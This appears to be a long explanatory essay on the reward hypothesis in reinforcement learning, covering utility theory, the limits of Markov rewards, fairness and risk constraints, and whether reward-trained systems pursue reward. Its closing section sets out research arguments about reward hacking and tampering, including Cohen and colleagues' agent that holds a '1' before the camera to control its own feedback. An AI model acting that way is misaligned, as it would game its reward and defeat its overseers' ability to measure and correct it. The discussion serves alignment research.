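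"Scalar" means that every reward is a single number on one scale. On this view, someone who wants to be both a good parent and a good doctor must have some rate at which they would trade one for the other. Warren McCulloch had argued in 1945 that an animal's values need not fall on one common scale. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward can't encode a goal if two of its outcomes are incomparable, meaning neither is better and they are not equally good.

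### From a useful tool to a claim about purpose

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter makes a modest claim as well as the sweeping one, which is that rewards have proved flexible in practice. It allows that the framework may not usefully represent every problem of learning to make decisions. Its examples include a walking robot that gets reward in proportion to its forward motion and a chess program that gets 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. These are good evidence that reward is a useful engineering tool. But engineers chose all these tasks, and mostly chose ones whose success is easy to score, so the examples are weak evidence about a purpose such as keeping a promise.

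*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* compares the reward hypothesis to the expected utility hypothesis in economics and says that both began as ways to organize thinking, but it counts the reward hypothesis among the field's dogmas.

Researchers extended the hypothesis to intelligence by combining it with a definition from John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name. McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world." If every goal amounts to maximizing reward, then intelligence is the computational part of the ability to maximize reward. Sutton draws this conclusion in AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), a conversation with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, where he says that a system with a general computational ability to maximize reward is intelligent "almost by definition." On this view intelligence comes in degrees, and Sutton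 considers cats highly intelligent.

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had turned a similar idea into a formula. They scored an agent by its expected total reward in every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gave simpler environments more weight:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the expected total reward (at most 1), and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Suppose there were only two environments, with programs of 3 and 6 bits. An agent that earned 0.8 in the first and 0.2 in the second would score 0.8/8 + 0.2/64, or about 0.103. One that earned 0.6 and 1 would score about 0.091, although its rewards add up to more. Nobody can calculate the full measure, because there is no general method for finding the shortest program. The measure also assumes the reward hypothesis, since each environment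 comes with a reward and the formula has no other way to represent a goal.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton still held to McCarthy's definition. He called reinforcement learning and large language models quite different points of view, and argued that predicting the next word is not a goal in the relevant sense because the prediction doesn't change what comes next. But developers also train these models by reward, as they did with ChatGPT, and his argument doesn't apply to that phase of training.

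### "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) goes further and proposes that intelligence and all its associated abilities serve the maximization of reward. Sutton wrote the paper with David Silver, who had led the work on AlphaGo, and two other colleagues. Researchers often give each ability its own objective, such as labeling objects correctly for perception or parsing sentences for language. Silver and colleagues think that a single reward in a rich enough world could produce all these abilities.

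Their first example is a squirrel whose reward is to be free of hunger. To get that reward, it has to recognize good nuts, handle them, plan where to hide them and remember where they are. It may also have to bluff other squirrels that would steal them. Their second example is a kitchen robot whose reward measures cleanliness, perhaps through occasional human inspection. It needs to tell clean utensils from dirty ones and remember where they go. Understanding conversation would help it predict messes, and social skills would help it persuade children to make less mess.

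This claim is easy to confuse with the reward hypothesis, and Silver and colleagues add a footnote to separate them.

| | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hypothesis | Reward can express every goal | A goal that no reward can express |
| Reward is enough | Maximizing one reward in a rich world can bring about all the abilities of intelligence | An ability that never helps an agent get more reward |

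Neither claim implies the other. Even if reward can express every goal, pursuing a goal in a simple world may take almost no intelligence. And a kitchen robot could develop every ability on the list even if no reward could express some unrelated goal.

The best evidence for the second claim comes from Go. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, became good at all three and discovered new openings, and its only rewards were 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, given at the end of each game. But a Go program can't win without playing well, whereas a robot rewarded for keeping a kitchen clean might lock the door, which takes no language or social skill. The argument works only if there is no easy way to get the reward. Silver and colleagues rely on this when they say that natural environments are complex enough to require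 sophisticated abilities.

They also accept that some knowledge has to come before learning. A newborn gazelle, for example, may need to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn about lions.

Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, objects that the proposal has much in common with radical behaviorism and with the economists' picture of people as calculating maximizers. A year earlier, Hanson had raised the comparison with behaviorism to Sutton, along with an old problem for Skinner. When a mother corrects a child's "we go to the store" to "we went," the child often keeps saying "go," and it is hard to identify the reward that eventually teaches the right form. Sutton replied that researchers in reinforcement learning aren't behaviorists, because they study the algorithms inside the mind. He also said that reward is enough to specify the problem but not to solve it. An agent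 may still need a model of the world, but the need to get reward would drive it to build one.

That answer weakens the objection, but it also narrows the claim. If reward only specifies the problem, the claim doesn't explain how a child, or any other learner, solves it.

### Where rewards come from

Somebody has to supply a machine's reward. Littman's lecture listed several ways to do this: a programmer can write it down, people can give feedback as the machine works, the machine can infer a reward from examples of good behavior, or a search modeled on evolution can find one. His example of a hard case was a car's air conditioning. It uses fuel to make the passengers comfortable, but comfort is difficult to measure and the passengers may disagree about it.

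The textbook rule is that reward comes from outside the agent, whoever supplies it. Sutton and Barto say that this boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent can know exactly how its rewards are computed and still find them hard to get, just as someone can know how a Rubik's cube works without being able to solve it.

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that the usual diagram of this arrangement is seriously misleading for animals. They divide the environment into an external part, which is the world, and an internal part, which consists of the bodily systems that turn sensations into reward. These systems belong to the animal but lie outside the part of it that learns. All rewards are therefore internal to the animal, but the learner can't set them as it likes.

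Those systems evolved, so an animal's reward might be expected to measure how well it survives and reproduces. Singh and colleagues tested this with simulated animals. They distinguished a *fitness function*, which scores an animal's whole life, from a *reward function*, which the animal learns from. They defined the best reward function as the one that leads learners to the highest average fitness across a range of environments.

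In one experiment the animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. The corners varied from life to life. Each step without hunger added 1 to its fitness. Water added nothing, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat, and thirst returned about ten steps after a drink on average. The animals learned by Q-learning, and the researchers compared 3,240 reward functions. This one did best:

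| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry animal got 0.04 less reward per step when it was also thirsty, although thirst had no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone included such a penalty. The size of the penalty mattered too, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the animals didn't eat often enough. The most obvious choice, a positive reward for each step without hunger and zero otherwise, did very poorly.

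With unlimited time, a Q-learner could in principle discover that drinking makes eating possible, and value water for that reason. If it is also rewarded for avoiding thirst, it doesn't have to make this discovery anew in each lifetime.

A second experiment produced something like curiosity. Food was kept in closed boxes and escaped unless the animal ate it immediately after opening one. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made opening a box slightly less unpleasant for a hungry animal than doing anything else. Animals with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes and were ready to eat as soon as food appeared.

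These results cast doubt on one claim in *Reward is enough*. Silver and colleagues suggest that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward, because many different rewards would call for similar abilities. That may be true of an ideal maximizer, but in the experiments, rewards that look equally sensible led to large differences in success for learners with a limited lifetime.

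The best rewards in both experiments also break the textbook's advice to reward what one wants done, not how to do it. They reward water and open boxes, which are means to food, much as captured pieces are means to winning at chess. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) notes that evolved and hand-written rewards often include such means, which speed up learning but can lead to behavior that serves the means at the expense of the end.

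It is therefore unclear which number represents an animal's goal. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) separates a terminal goal, which operates across generations, from the instrumental goals of a single life, such as regulating temperature and acidity in a bacterium. In the simulations, fitness was the researchers' standard, and the animals had no access to it. They learned only from reward. An animal opened empty boxes because it had been rewarded for opening them, even though it gained no fitness.

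### Does every behavior maximize some reward?

Critics can also object that the hypothesis is true only because it is empty. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) shows how to construct a reward for any policy with one fixed action in each state. The agent gets 1 for taking that action and −1 for anything else, so the policy is optimal by construction. For example, the can-collecting robot that always recharges and never picks up a can would earn 1 for every recharge. Its return would be 10 when γ is 0.9, and no policy could do better. An even simpler reward is zero for everything, which every policy maximizes.

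Silver and colleagues accept that a suitably chosen reward can encode any behavior, but say that their claim is much stronger. That defends their account of intelligence, but not the hypothesis about goals.

Thorndike's law faced a similar charge, and Meehl answered that a reinforcer must also work in situations other than the one that identified it. The same test applies here. Suppose an observer sees the robot search on a high battery and recharge on a low one. Either a reward of 1 per can or a reward of 1 for following that exact policy would explain this. Now suppose cans become so plentiful that a search on a low battery collects four. Searching forever from a low battery then returns 40, far more than recharging does. The first reward predicts that the robot will eventually stop recharging, and the second predicts no change. The second only restates the policy as a reward, so it can't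 predict anything the policy doesn't already predict, and it is hardly a way of thinking *well* about what the robot is for.

Abel and Ho (2026) point out in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that real goals can also be combined. They imagine a rat that wants a big cheese and detours to one side to collect a small one on the way. In another situation, the small cheese is on the other side. If the rat wants all three cheeses, averaging the two routes might send it straight up the middle, past both small ones. It has to combine the goals first and then plan a new route. Rewards make this easy, since one can add a reward for each cheese, but a reward that only reproduces an old route doesn't help the rat find a new one.

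A stricter reply changes what counts as a goal. Abel and Ho argue that a reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences it stands for. On this view, a goal has to rank all possible policies, not just pick out the best. Bowling, Martin and colleagues treat goals as preferences in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, as does *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*.

The recipe is no longer guaranteed to work. Suppose a designer most wants the robot to search when its battery is high and recharge when it is low. The next best policy is always to recharge, which is useless but harmless, and the worst is always to search, which wears out the battery. Starting from a high battery, the recipe gives these policies returns of 10, −10 and −8, respectively, so it puts the last two in the wrong order. Different rewards would produce the designer's ranking, but for some rankings no choice of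 rewards will work.

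## Which goals a single reward number can and cannot express

A sum of rewards gives every policy a single score, so it can match a designer's ranking of policies only if single scores can represent that ranking. Some rankings can't be represented this way, and in the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which ones can, as part of their work on games and markets. The most complete answer so far to the reward hypothesis builds on their theorem.

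### Four conditions for ranking outcomes by a number

Von Neumann and Morgenstern imagined someone choosing between gambles, each of which is a list of outcomes and their probabilities. They placed four conditions on this person's preferences:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C |
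| Independence | If A is better than B, then a chance of A is better than the same chance of B, as long as the alternative is the same |
| Continuity | If A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B |

The starved rats described earlier violate transitivity, because their preferences among food, sex and avoiding pain ran in a circle. Bowling and colleagues illustrate independence with a coin flip that gives fruit on heads and chocolate on tails. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana should also prefer the flip where the fruit is an apple to the one where it is a banana.

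These conditions make it possible to measure how much someone likes something. Suppose a person likes chocolate best and bananas least, and we score chocolate as 1 and a banana as 0. Continuity means that some gamble between the two is exactly as good as an apple. If that gamble gives a 70 percent chance of chocolate and a banana otherwise, the apple scores 0.7. Independence means that the gamble can replace the apple in any other gamble. A coin toss between an apple and chocolate is then as good as an 85 percent chance of chocolate, since 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.85. Every gamble can be converted to a chance of chocolate in this way, and the person prefers the gamble with the higher chance.

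Economists call these numbers utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences meet the four conditions if and only if outcomes can be assigned utilities so that ranking gambles by expected utility matches the preferences. As with Celsius and Fahrenheit, the zero and the size of the unit are arbitrary. If chocolate were 30 and a banana 10, for example, the apple would be 24.

### From one utility to a sum of rewards

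For a learning agent, an outcome is its whole history of observations and actions. Utility is a score for that whole history. Bowling and colleagues asked when it can be divided into rewards that the agent receives one step at a time.

Each step's reward can be the change in utility that the step produces. If the history so far has a utility of 4 and the next step raises it to 6, the reward for that step is 2. The rewards then add up to the utility of the whole history. So a reward can express any goal that meets the four conditions, provided that the reward may depend on everything that has happened. An agent or observer with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward, and standard algorithms assume a reward that depends only on the latest step.

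To get that simpler kind of reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, temporal γ-indifference. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same experience t in front of both. The condition requires this to multiply the difference in value between A and B by a number γ(t), which may depend on t but not on A or B. Stated purely in terms of preferences, these two gambles must be equally good:

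- t then A with probability 1/(1 + γ), or B with probability γ/(1 + γ)
- t then B with probability 1/(1 + γ), or A with probability γ/(1 + γ)

Let t be an hour in a queue, A a concert and B a film. If γ is 1, both gambles are coin tosses. One gives either the concert after the queue or the film at once. The other gives either the film after the queue or the concert at once. The condition requires even someone who much prefers concerts to be indifferent between the gambles, because they differ only in which event the queue delays. If γ is below 1, the delay matters, and the probabilities shift to compensate.

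The theorem is that preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are rewards r and discounts γ, with γ between 0 and 1, such that

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every experience t and history h. The main step of the proof is short. Give the empty history, in which nothing happens, a utility of 0, and let r(t) be the utility of t alone. Now let A be h and B be the empty history. The two gambles have the same expected utility, and multiplying both sides by 1 + γ gives exactly this equation. Applying it again to the rest of the history, and then to the rest of that, turns the utility into a discounted sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues have also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

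The discount can vary from one experience to the next. A constant 0.9 gives ordinary discounting, 1 gives a plain sum, and 0 at the end of a game cuts off whatever comes later. The reward hypothesis mentions a sum but no discount rate, and the preferences determine the missing rate. If a can is worth 1 and two cans in a row are worth 1.9, the discount is 0.9. The preferences also determine which reward counts as zero, because they compare short histories with long ones. Adding 1 to every reward would make a long history look better just for being long.

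Bowling and colleagues present the theorem as neither confirming nor refuting the hypothesis. The theorem shifts the debate to its five conditions and to the assumption that a goal is a ranking of histories. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, for example, accepts the theorem but uses those conditions to argue that open-ended evolution is goal-directed in a different sense.

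People often violate such conditions, as the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in many experiments. Bowling and colleagues reply that the theorem concerns what someone wants, not how well they pursue it. That reply accounts for people who violate a condition by mistake, but not for someone who considers it carefully and still rejects it.

### The smallest goal that no reward can express

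Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) had already approached the problem from the designer's side in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They imagine that Alice has a task in mind and must choose a reward for Bob to maximize. The environment is fixed, and the reward may depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. Alice's task can take three forms: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. Either ranking may leave some pairs unranked. They proved that each form includes some tasks that no such reward can express.

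Their simplest example needs only two states and two actions. Suppose a kitchen robot serves lunch, then dinner, then lunch again, whatever it cooks. At each meal it can make soup or salad. The designer wants the two meals to differ and doesn't mind which comes first. Let a and b be the rewards for soup and salad at lunch, and c and d the rewards for soup and salad at dinner. Counting from lunch, a day is worth:

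| Lunch | Dinner | Value of a day |
|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | a + γd |
| Salad | Soup | b + γc |
| Soup | Soup | a + γc |
| Salad | Salad | b + γd |

The values of the two varied menus add up to a + b + γ(c + d), and so do the values of the two repetitive ones. If both varied menus are optimal, with a value of M, each pair adds up to 2M. Neither repetitive menu can be worth more than M, so both must be worth exactly M. Any reward that makes both varied menus optimal therefore makes all four optimal. Even if the varied menus have different values, they can't both beat the repetitive ones, because the varied pair would then have a higher total.

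The designer could settle for one good menu by giving 1 for soup at lunch, 1 for salad at dinner and 0 otherwise. The best policy is then acceptable, but salad followed by soup, which is just as acceptable, gets the lowest value. This matters because, as Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a learner in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the others correctly.

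Some similar goals cause no trouble. If the designer only wants to avoid salad twice in a day, a reward of 1 for each soup ranks the two-salad menu below the other three, although it can't make those three equal. A reward may therefore fail to reproduce the way Ashby's homeostat treated all tolerable settings alike.

Abel and colleagues also give an example in which two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches. No reward can make one policy better than the other, but this is a weak objection to the reward hypothesis because both policies lead to exactly the same events. A goal that ranks histories would therefore rank the two policies equally.

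### Testing whether a task has a reward

Alice can use linear programming to find out whether her task has a reward. A policy's return is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards. The reward for taking an action in a state is weighted by the expected number of times the policy takes that action there, with later times discounted. Requiring one policy to beat another therefore gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

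If Alice has listed acceptable policies, the program doesn't need to compare them with every other policy. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies that always make the same choice in the same state. If just one is acceptable, it only has to beat the eight that differ from it in a single state. Any other policy can be improved by changing its choice in one state at a time until it is optimal, and if this ends at the acceptable policy, the last change must start from one of those eight.

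Abel and colleagues ran this test on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In almost every setting they tried, they found some sets that no reward could express, and the share of such sets grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. In another test, the algorithm produced a reward for two very cautious routes past a fire. A Q-learner trained on this reward learned one of the routes exactly. The usual reward, 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behavior.

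The method becomes impractical in general if the rewards must come from a short list such as 0 and 1. It also requires Alice to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that suits both.

### Adding memory

The kitchen robot's goal violates temporal γ-indifference, which says that putting the same experience in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them but can't reverse their order. For this robot, salad is the better dinner if lunch was soup, but soup is better if lunch was salad, so changing lunch reverses the order.

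Including lunch in the state solves this. Dinner after soup and dinner after salad become separate states, and the robot gets a reward of 1 for choosing the dish it didn't have at lunch. This works for any goal that meets the first four conditions, because the state can in principle record the whole history. But learning takes longer with a larger state space. Recording the last ten choices between soup and salad, for example, would split each state into 1,024.

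Often a robot needs to remember very little to pursue a goal. To fetch coffee and then deliver it, a robot only has to know whether it has the coffee. Researchers express such goals with reward machines, which move from one stage to the next as events occur and give rewards that depend on the stage. Abel and Ho list these among the languages for goals that can express more than an ordinary reward and still work with dynamic programming. If the designer kept track of the stage but sent the robot only the reward, the same action would sometimes earn a reward and sometimes not, for no reason the robot could detect.

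### Values with no common scale

A longer memory doesn't help with goals that violate the first four conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* questions completeness, using pairs that may be impossible to compare, such as happiness and justice, or a walk on the beach and breakfast. Calling such things equally good doesn't solve the problem. If a job in an orchestra and a job in a hospital were equally good, a slightly higher salary at the hospital should settle the choice, but for many people it wouldn't.

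People sometimes choose between options when they think neither is better, so a defender of the hypothesis can't infer a ranking just because the person has to take one of the jobs. A more promising reply is to give the agent a separate reward for each value. One policy then counts as better than another only if it does at least as well on every value and better on at least one. If three policies score 10, 6 and 2 for happiness and 2, 6 and 9 for justice, none of them is better than another, so the agent still needs a rule beyond the rewards for picking one.

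*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that both animals and machines need several rewards. It replies to Silver and colleagues, who had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Part of its evidence is that an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. This difference doesn't rule out a single number, since the state can include how hungry the animal is and the reward can depend on it.

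Their argument about flexibility is stronger. Suppose a robot separately predicts how many cans it will collect and how much noise it will make. If its owner decides that noise matters twice as much, the robot can immediately recalculate the value of each policy it knows. A robot that has only received the combined number has to learn those values again. The rats that stopped pressing a lever after their food was spoiled showed the same kind of flexibility. But this argument concerns how easily an agent can change its goal, and a single number may still express each goal.

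### Fairness and limits

Skalse and Abate proved that a weighted sum is the only way to merge several rewards into one without changing the ranking of policies. A weighted sum cannot express many sensible goals.

A single reward number can't express the goal of doing as well as possible for whoever is worst off. Suppose a robot can give ten hours of care to one of two patients but can't split the time, and each policy is scored by the hours the worse-off patient can expect. Always choosing the same patient scores 0, because the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin scores 5, because each patient can expect five hours. This violates the independence axiom, which requires a coin toss between two equally good options to be exactly as good as either.

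The designer could instead score the hours that the worse-off patient actually gets. The coin toss then scores 0 as well, because one patient always gets none. This goal satisfies independence, and a single reward at the end of the day can express it if the state records how much care each patient has had. But the designer must give up the idea that tossing a coin is fairer than picking someone.

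Limits on an average also conflict with independence. Suppose a ferry company wants as much profit as possible while keeping its average emissions to 5 tons a day:

| Plan | Profit per day | Emissions per day |
|---|---|---|
| Slow service | 4 | 5 |
| Fast service | 10 | 8 |
| Stay in port | 0 | 0 |

Slow service is better than fast service because fast service breaks the limit. But if the company stays in port half the time, both plans are within the limit, and fast service is better because it brings a profit of 5 while slow service brings 2. Mixing each plan with the same third plan, staying in port, has reversed their order.

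The standard reply is to put a price on each ton of emissions and subtract the total cost from the profit. The company's best plan is to run the fast service five days in eight, for an average profit of 6.25 and emissions of exactly 5 tons. At any price below 1.25 per ton, running the fast service every day maximizes the reward, and at any price above 1.25, staying in port does. At 1.25, the best plan maximizes the reward, but so do the other two. The right price also depends on the plans available, so the designer has to solve much of the problem before setting the reward.

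### Priorities that allow no trade

Some people would not accept any extra risk of killing someone, no matter how many soda cans they got in return. This priority violates continuity, because no gamble between a good day and a death is exactly as good to them as an ordinary day. With any finite penalty for injury, a robot that maximizes reward will accept some small risk of injury for one more can. If its reward is 1 for a can and −1,000 for an injury, it will accept an extra risk of one in 2,000. If the penalty is a billion, it will accept one in two billion.

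In practice, a large penalty may be enough. Suppose the designer knows every policy the robot could follow, and any two that differ in risk differ by at least one in a thousand. If the robot could gain at most 100 cans, a penalty above 100,000 always puts safety first. But Skalse and Abate's proof also covers policies that choose at random, and two of those can differ in risk by an arbitrarily small amount.

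In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) worked out what replaces a single reward when continuity fails. They build on work from the 1950s by Melvin Hausner, who proved that preferences meeting the other three conditions still have utilities, but each utility is a list of numbers. The lists are ordered like words in a dictionary, so the second number matters only when the first numbers are equal. With one intolerable outcome, two numbers are enough. The first depends only on the probability of avoiding that outcome, and the second measures ordinary reward.

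In one example, leaving certain squares of a grid carries a 10 percent risk of disaster. From one square, the agent goes left because that route is safer, even though the reward on the right is larger. From another square, both routes are equally risky, so the agent goes right for the larger reward.

Much of the usual theory still holds after this change. With discounting, there is still a policy that is best from every starting state and never needs to choose at random. Problems with a limit on an average, like the ferry company's, may have no such policy.

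But a robot that gives safety strict priority will stay on its charger forever if searching for cans carries any risk at all. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that goals with no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice, and that finding the best policy for them remains difficult.

### Caution about the total

The earlier example of a cautious robot, in which ten cans were worth only 8, works for a single search but not if the designer cares about the day's total. Suppose the robot has time for one more search, and the goal is to maximize its chance of having at least ten cans by closing time. The hallway always has one can, and the storeroom has six or none with equal probability. The robot should search the hallway if it has nine cans and the storeroom if it has five. If its state doesn't include the total, no reward can favor both choices.

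Skalse and Abate proved a general version of this for discount rates of at least one half. If two rewards rank all conceivable sequences of states and actions in the same way, one return is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. A designer therefore can't transform the return with any of the curves economists use to represent caution, such as a logarithm. Some environments are exceptions, such as those where no state can recur before the task ends, because each state may already reveal what has happened.

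The goal of ten cans violates only temporal γ-indifference, so memory can fix it. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add one number to the state, which they call the stock. It records past reward and changes at each step by the rule

new stock = (old stock + reward) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. Without discounting, the stock is the total reward so far plus the starting value the designer chose.

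With this addition, an agent can aim for a return close to a target, or aim to do well in the worst few percent of cases. In tasks of limited length, it can also maximize the chance of passing a threshold, as the robot must here. The method works for several totals at once, each with its own target, so it covers Ashby's kind of goal. Ávila Pires and colleagues trained a single agent to play the video game Pong to any final score within a range, which they requested by setting its initial stock.

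The extra number makes learning harder, because the agent must learn what to do for each combination of state and stock. Even with it, reward can't express every kind of caution. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* cites a case the economist Maurice Allais devised in 1953. Many people would rather have a million dollars for certain than a gamble with an 89 percent chance of one million, a 10 percent chance of five million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet many of them also prefer a 10 percent chance of five million to an 11 percent chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89 percent chance of one million removed from both options. By independence, removing it should not change which option a person prefers.

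One can call this a mistake, or one can describe the outcomes more fully, since getting nothing may be worse after turning down a guaranteed million than after losing a lottery one expected to lose. Under the fuller description, independence holds, but the value of an outcome depends on something that never happened.

### What could have happened

Skalse and Abate call goals of this kind modal because they concern what is possible as well as what occurs. Their example is an instruction always to be able to return to the starting point, which a robot can obey without ever going back. If two robots take the same route through identical rooms but a door locks behind one of them, only the other obeys. The goal ranks the two cases differently although their histories are the same. It therefore conflicts with the assumption that goals are rankings of histories, even before any of the five conditions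 applies.

In a single known environment, a reward can still express the goal. The designer can list every state from which the robot couldn't return and penalize the robot for entering any of them. Skalse and Abate proved that this is possible for any modal goal, but that no single reward works in every environment unless the goal didn't really depend on what was possible. If someone changes the locks, the list is out of date. Making the list also requires knowing the environment, which reinforcement learning was meant to make unnecessary.

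The robot could instead learn a model of the building and use it to work out which rooms are traps. Researchers have built similar agents to avoid harmful side effects. Such goals may also transfer better from a simulation to the real world. If the simulation underestimates how often accidents happen, a robot that avoids places where they could easily happen still has some protection. But with a learned model, the robot's reward would depend on its own beliefs about what it could do. If it wrongly believed that a trap's door would open, it would get no penalty for walking in.

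## Whether a system trained by reward pursues reward

Even if a reward expresses the designer's goal exactly, a system trained with it may end up with a different goal. This is easy to miss because people use the word "reward" for three things. In the mathematics, reward is the quantity whose expected sum defines the best policy. During training, it is a signal that changes the system's weights. It could also be something the trained system acts to obtain, as a rat may press a lever for food. Every reinforcement learner has a reward in the first two senses, but researchers disagree about when one also acts to obtain reward.

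### One update in numbers

Williams's REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient method, meaning one that adjusts a policy's weights in the direction that raises expected reward. Suppose the can-collecting robot has a single weight, w, which affects whether it picks up a can. The input x is 1 when its camera shows a can, and the robot then picks it up with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). With w at 0, p is 0.5. The robot picks up a can, so y is 1. With a learning speed of 0.2 and no baseline, the weight changes by

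Δw = 0.2 × r × (y − p) × x = 0.2 × r × 0.5 = 0.1r

| Reward for this can | Change in w | Chance of picking up the next can |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.2 | 0.45 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | +0.2 | 0.55 |
| 4 | +0.4 | 0.60 |

The reward r sets only the size and direction of the change in the weights w. When the next can appears, the robot computes p from x and w, without using r. If the designer disconnects the reward after training, the robot keeps acting exactly as before. The same holds for a language model with billions of weights, where y is the choice of a word and r is a score for the whole answer.

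A designer can also give the system its reward as an observation, and a language model can read about its grader in its training text or in the files it is working on, but training by reward requires neither. *Two notions of a goal* (2025) adds that once training stops, the system acts without learning, whereas people do both at once. Any goal the system has after training must therefore come from the weights the updates produced.

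### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, who had written a doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning, built an argument on this mechanism in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He suggested replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to avoid its pleasant associations. He defined a reward optimizer as an agent that reliably chooses to get the reward without completing the task rather than complete the task without getting the reward. Like outcome devaluation in rats, this test separates two things that normally occur together.

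Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. While the robot does this, its network is running computations about trash, grippers and bins, and each press strengthens them. Later the robot learns what the button does. It could press the button itself, but training has never strengthened any computation that aims at the button. Turner adds that a robot intelligent enough to foresee the effects would have a reason not to press it, because doing so would train the robot to press the button instead of picking up trash. He thinks people avoid addictive drugs for much the same reason.

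Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't mean they will pursue it. Evolution selected for reproductive success, yet few people make that their aim. Selection also favors pursuing anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in the room, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

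Convergence proofs, such as the one for Q-learning, guarantee a policy that maximizes reward only if the agent keeps trying every action. Turner points out that a person who learned this way would inevitably try cocaine, and that a robot would soon wreck itself.

Some of the argument's weak points appear in the essay itself. Turner asks why a robot trained in a blue room should come to care about reward rather than blue walls. One answer is that reward stays constant as the surroundings change, and may be one of the few things that training on mazes, sonnets and computer programs has in common. Turner grants that broad training could strengthen thoughts about reward, but says it would favor doing the tasks just as strongly. He also concedes in a footnote that most people would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over pizza without the pleasure. That looks like choosing reward over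 the task, unless pleasure and the brain's reward signal are different things, as Turner suspects.

He later limited the argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment, and the essay says that he had not analyzed language models that learn from text before they learn from reward. This gap now matters because a language model, unlike the trash robot, has already learned about rewards, graders and cheating from text when its reward training begins. Thoughts about reward can therefore be present during an update, and the update can strengthen them. Turner has since withdrawn the argument that such thoughts would come too late to matter, though he still expects that ordinary training won't produce a reward optimizer.

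### A learner that models the source of its reward

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider a different kind of system, an agent that learns a model of how its actions lead to reward and then plans to get as much reward as it can.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter explain the argument in *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation. They imagine a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses, that reward equals the number on the box and that reward equals the number the camera sees. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the box. If the box shows 0.4, the first hypothesis predicts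 a reward of 0.4 and the second predicts 1. The agent receives 1, so its best plan from then on is to keep a 1 in front of the camera, whatever happens to the world.

Cohen and colleagues imagine a box that always reports correctly how good the world is, so a more accurate measure would not help. The reward still has to reach the agent through a physical signal. The agent may conclude that the arrival of this signal is what matters, and they argue that "no observation can refute that."

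The conclusion assumes that the agent plans rationally, that it loses little by running the test, and that it doesn't start with a strong bias toward the box hypothesis. Designers might also build the agent so that it has no reason to tamper. If it scores imagined futures with its present reward function, it gains nothing by replacing that function with one that always returns 1, because the old function still does the scoring. But this requires a reward function that someone can write down and give to the agent, whereas the agent in the story of the box has to infer what is good from the rewards it receives.

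In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen answered Turner's argument. He argued that an agent that has to do well at one unfamiliar video game after another must find out during each game what counts as success. It must therefore treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it may be able to interfere with that observation. Cohen also doubts that a system that wasn't trying to collect reward could collect far more of it than any person could.

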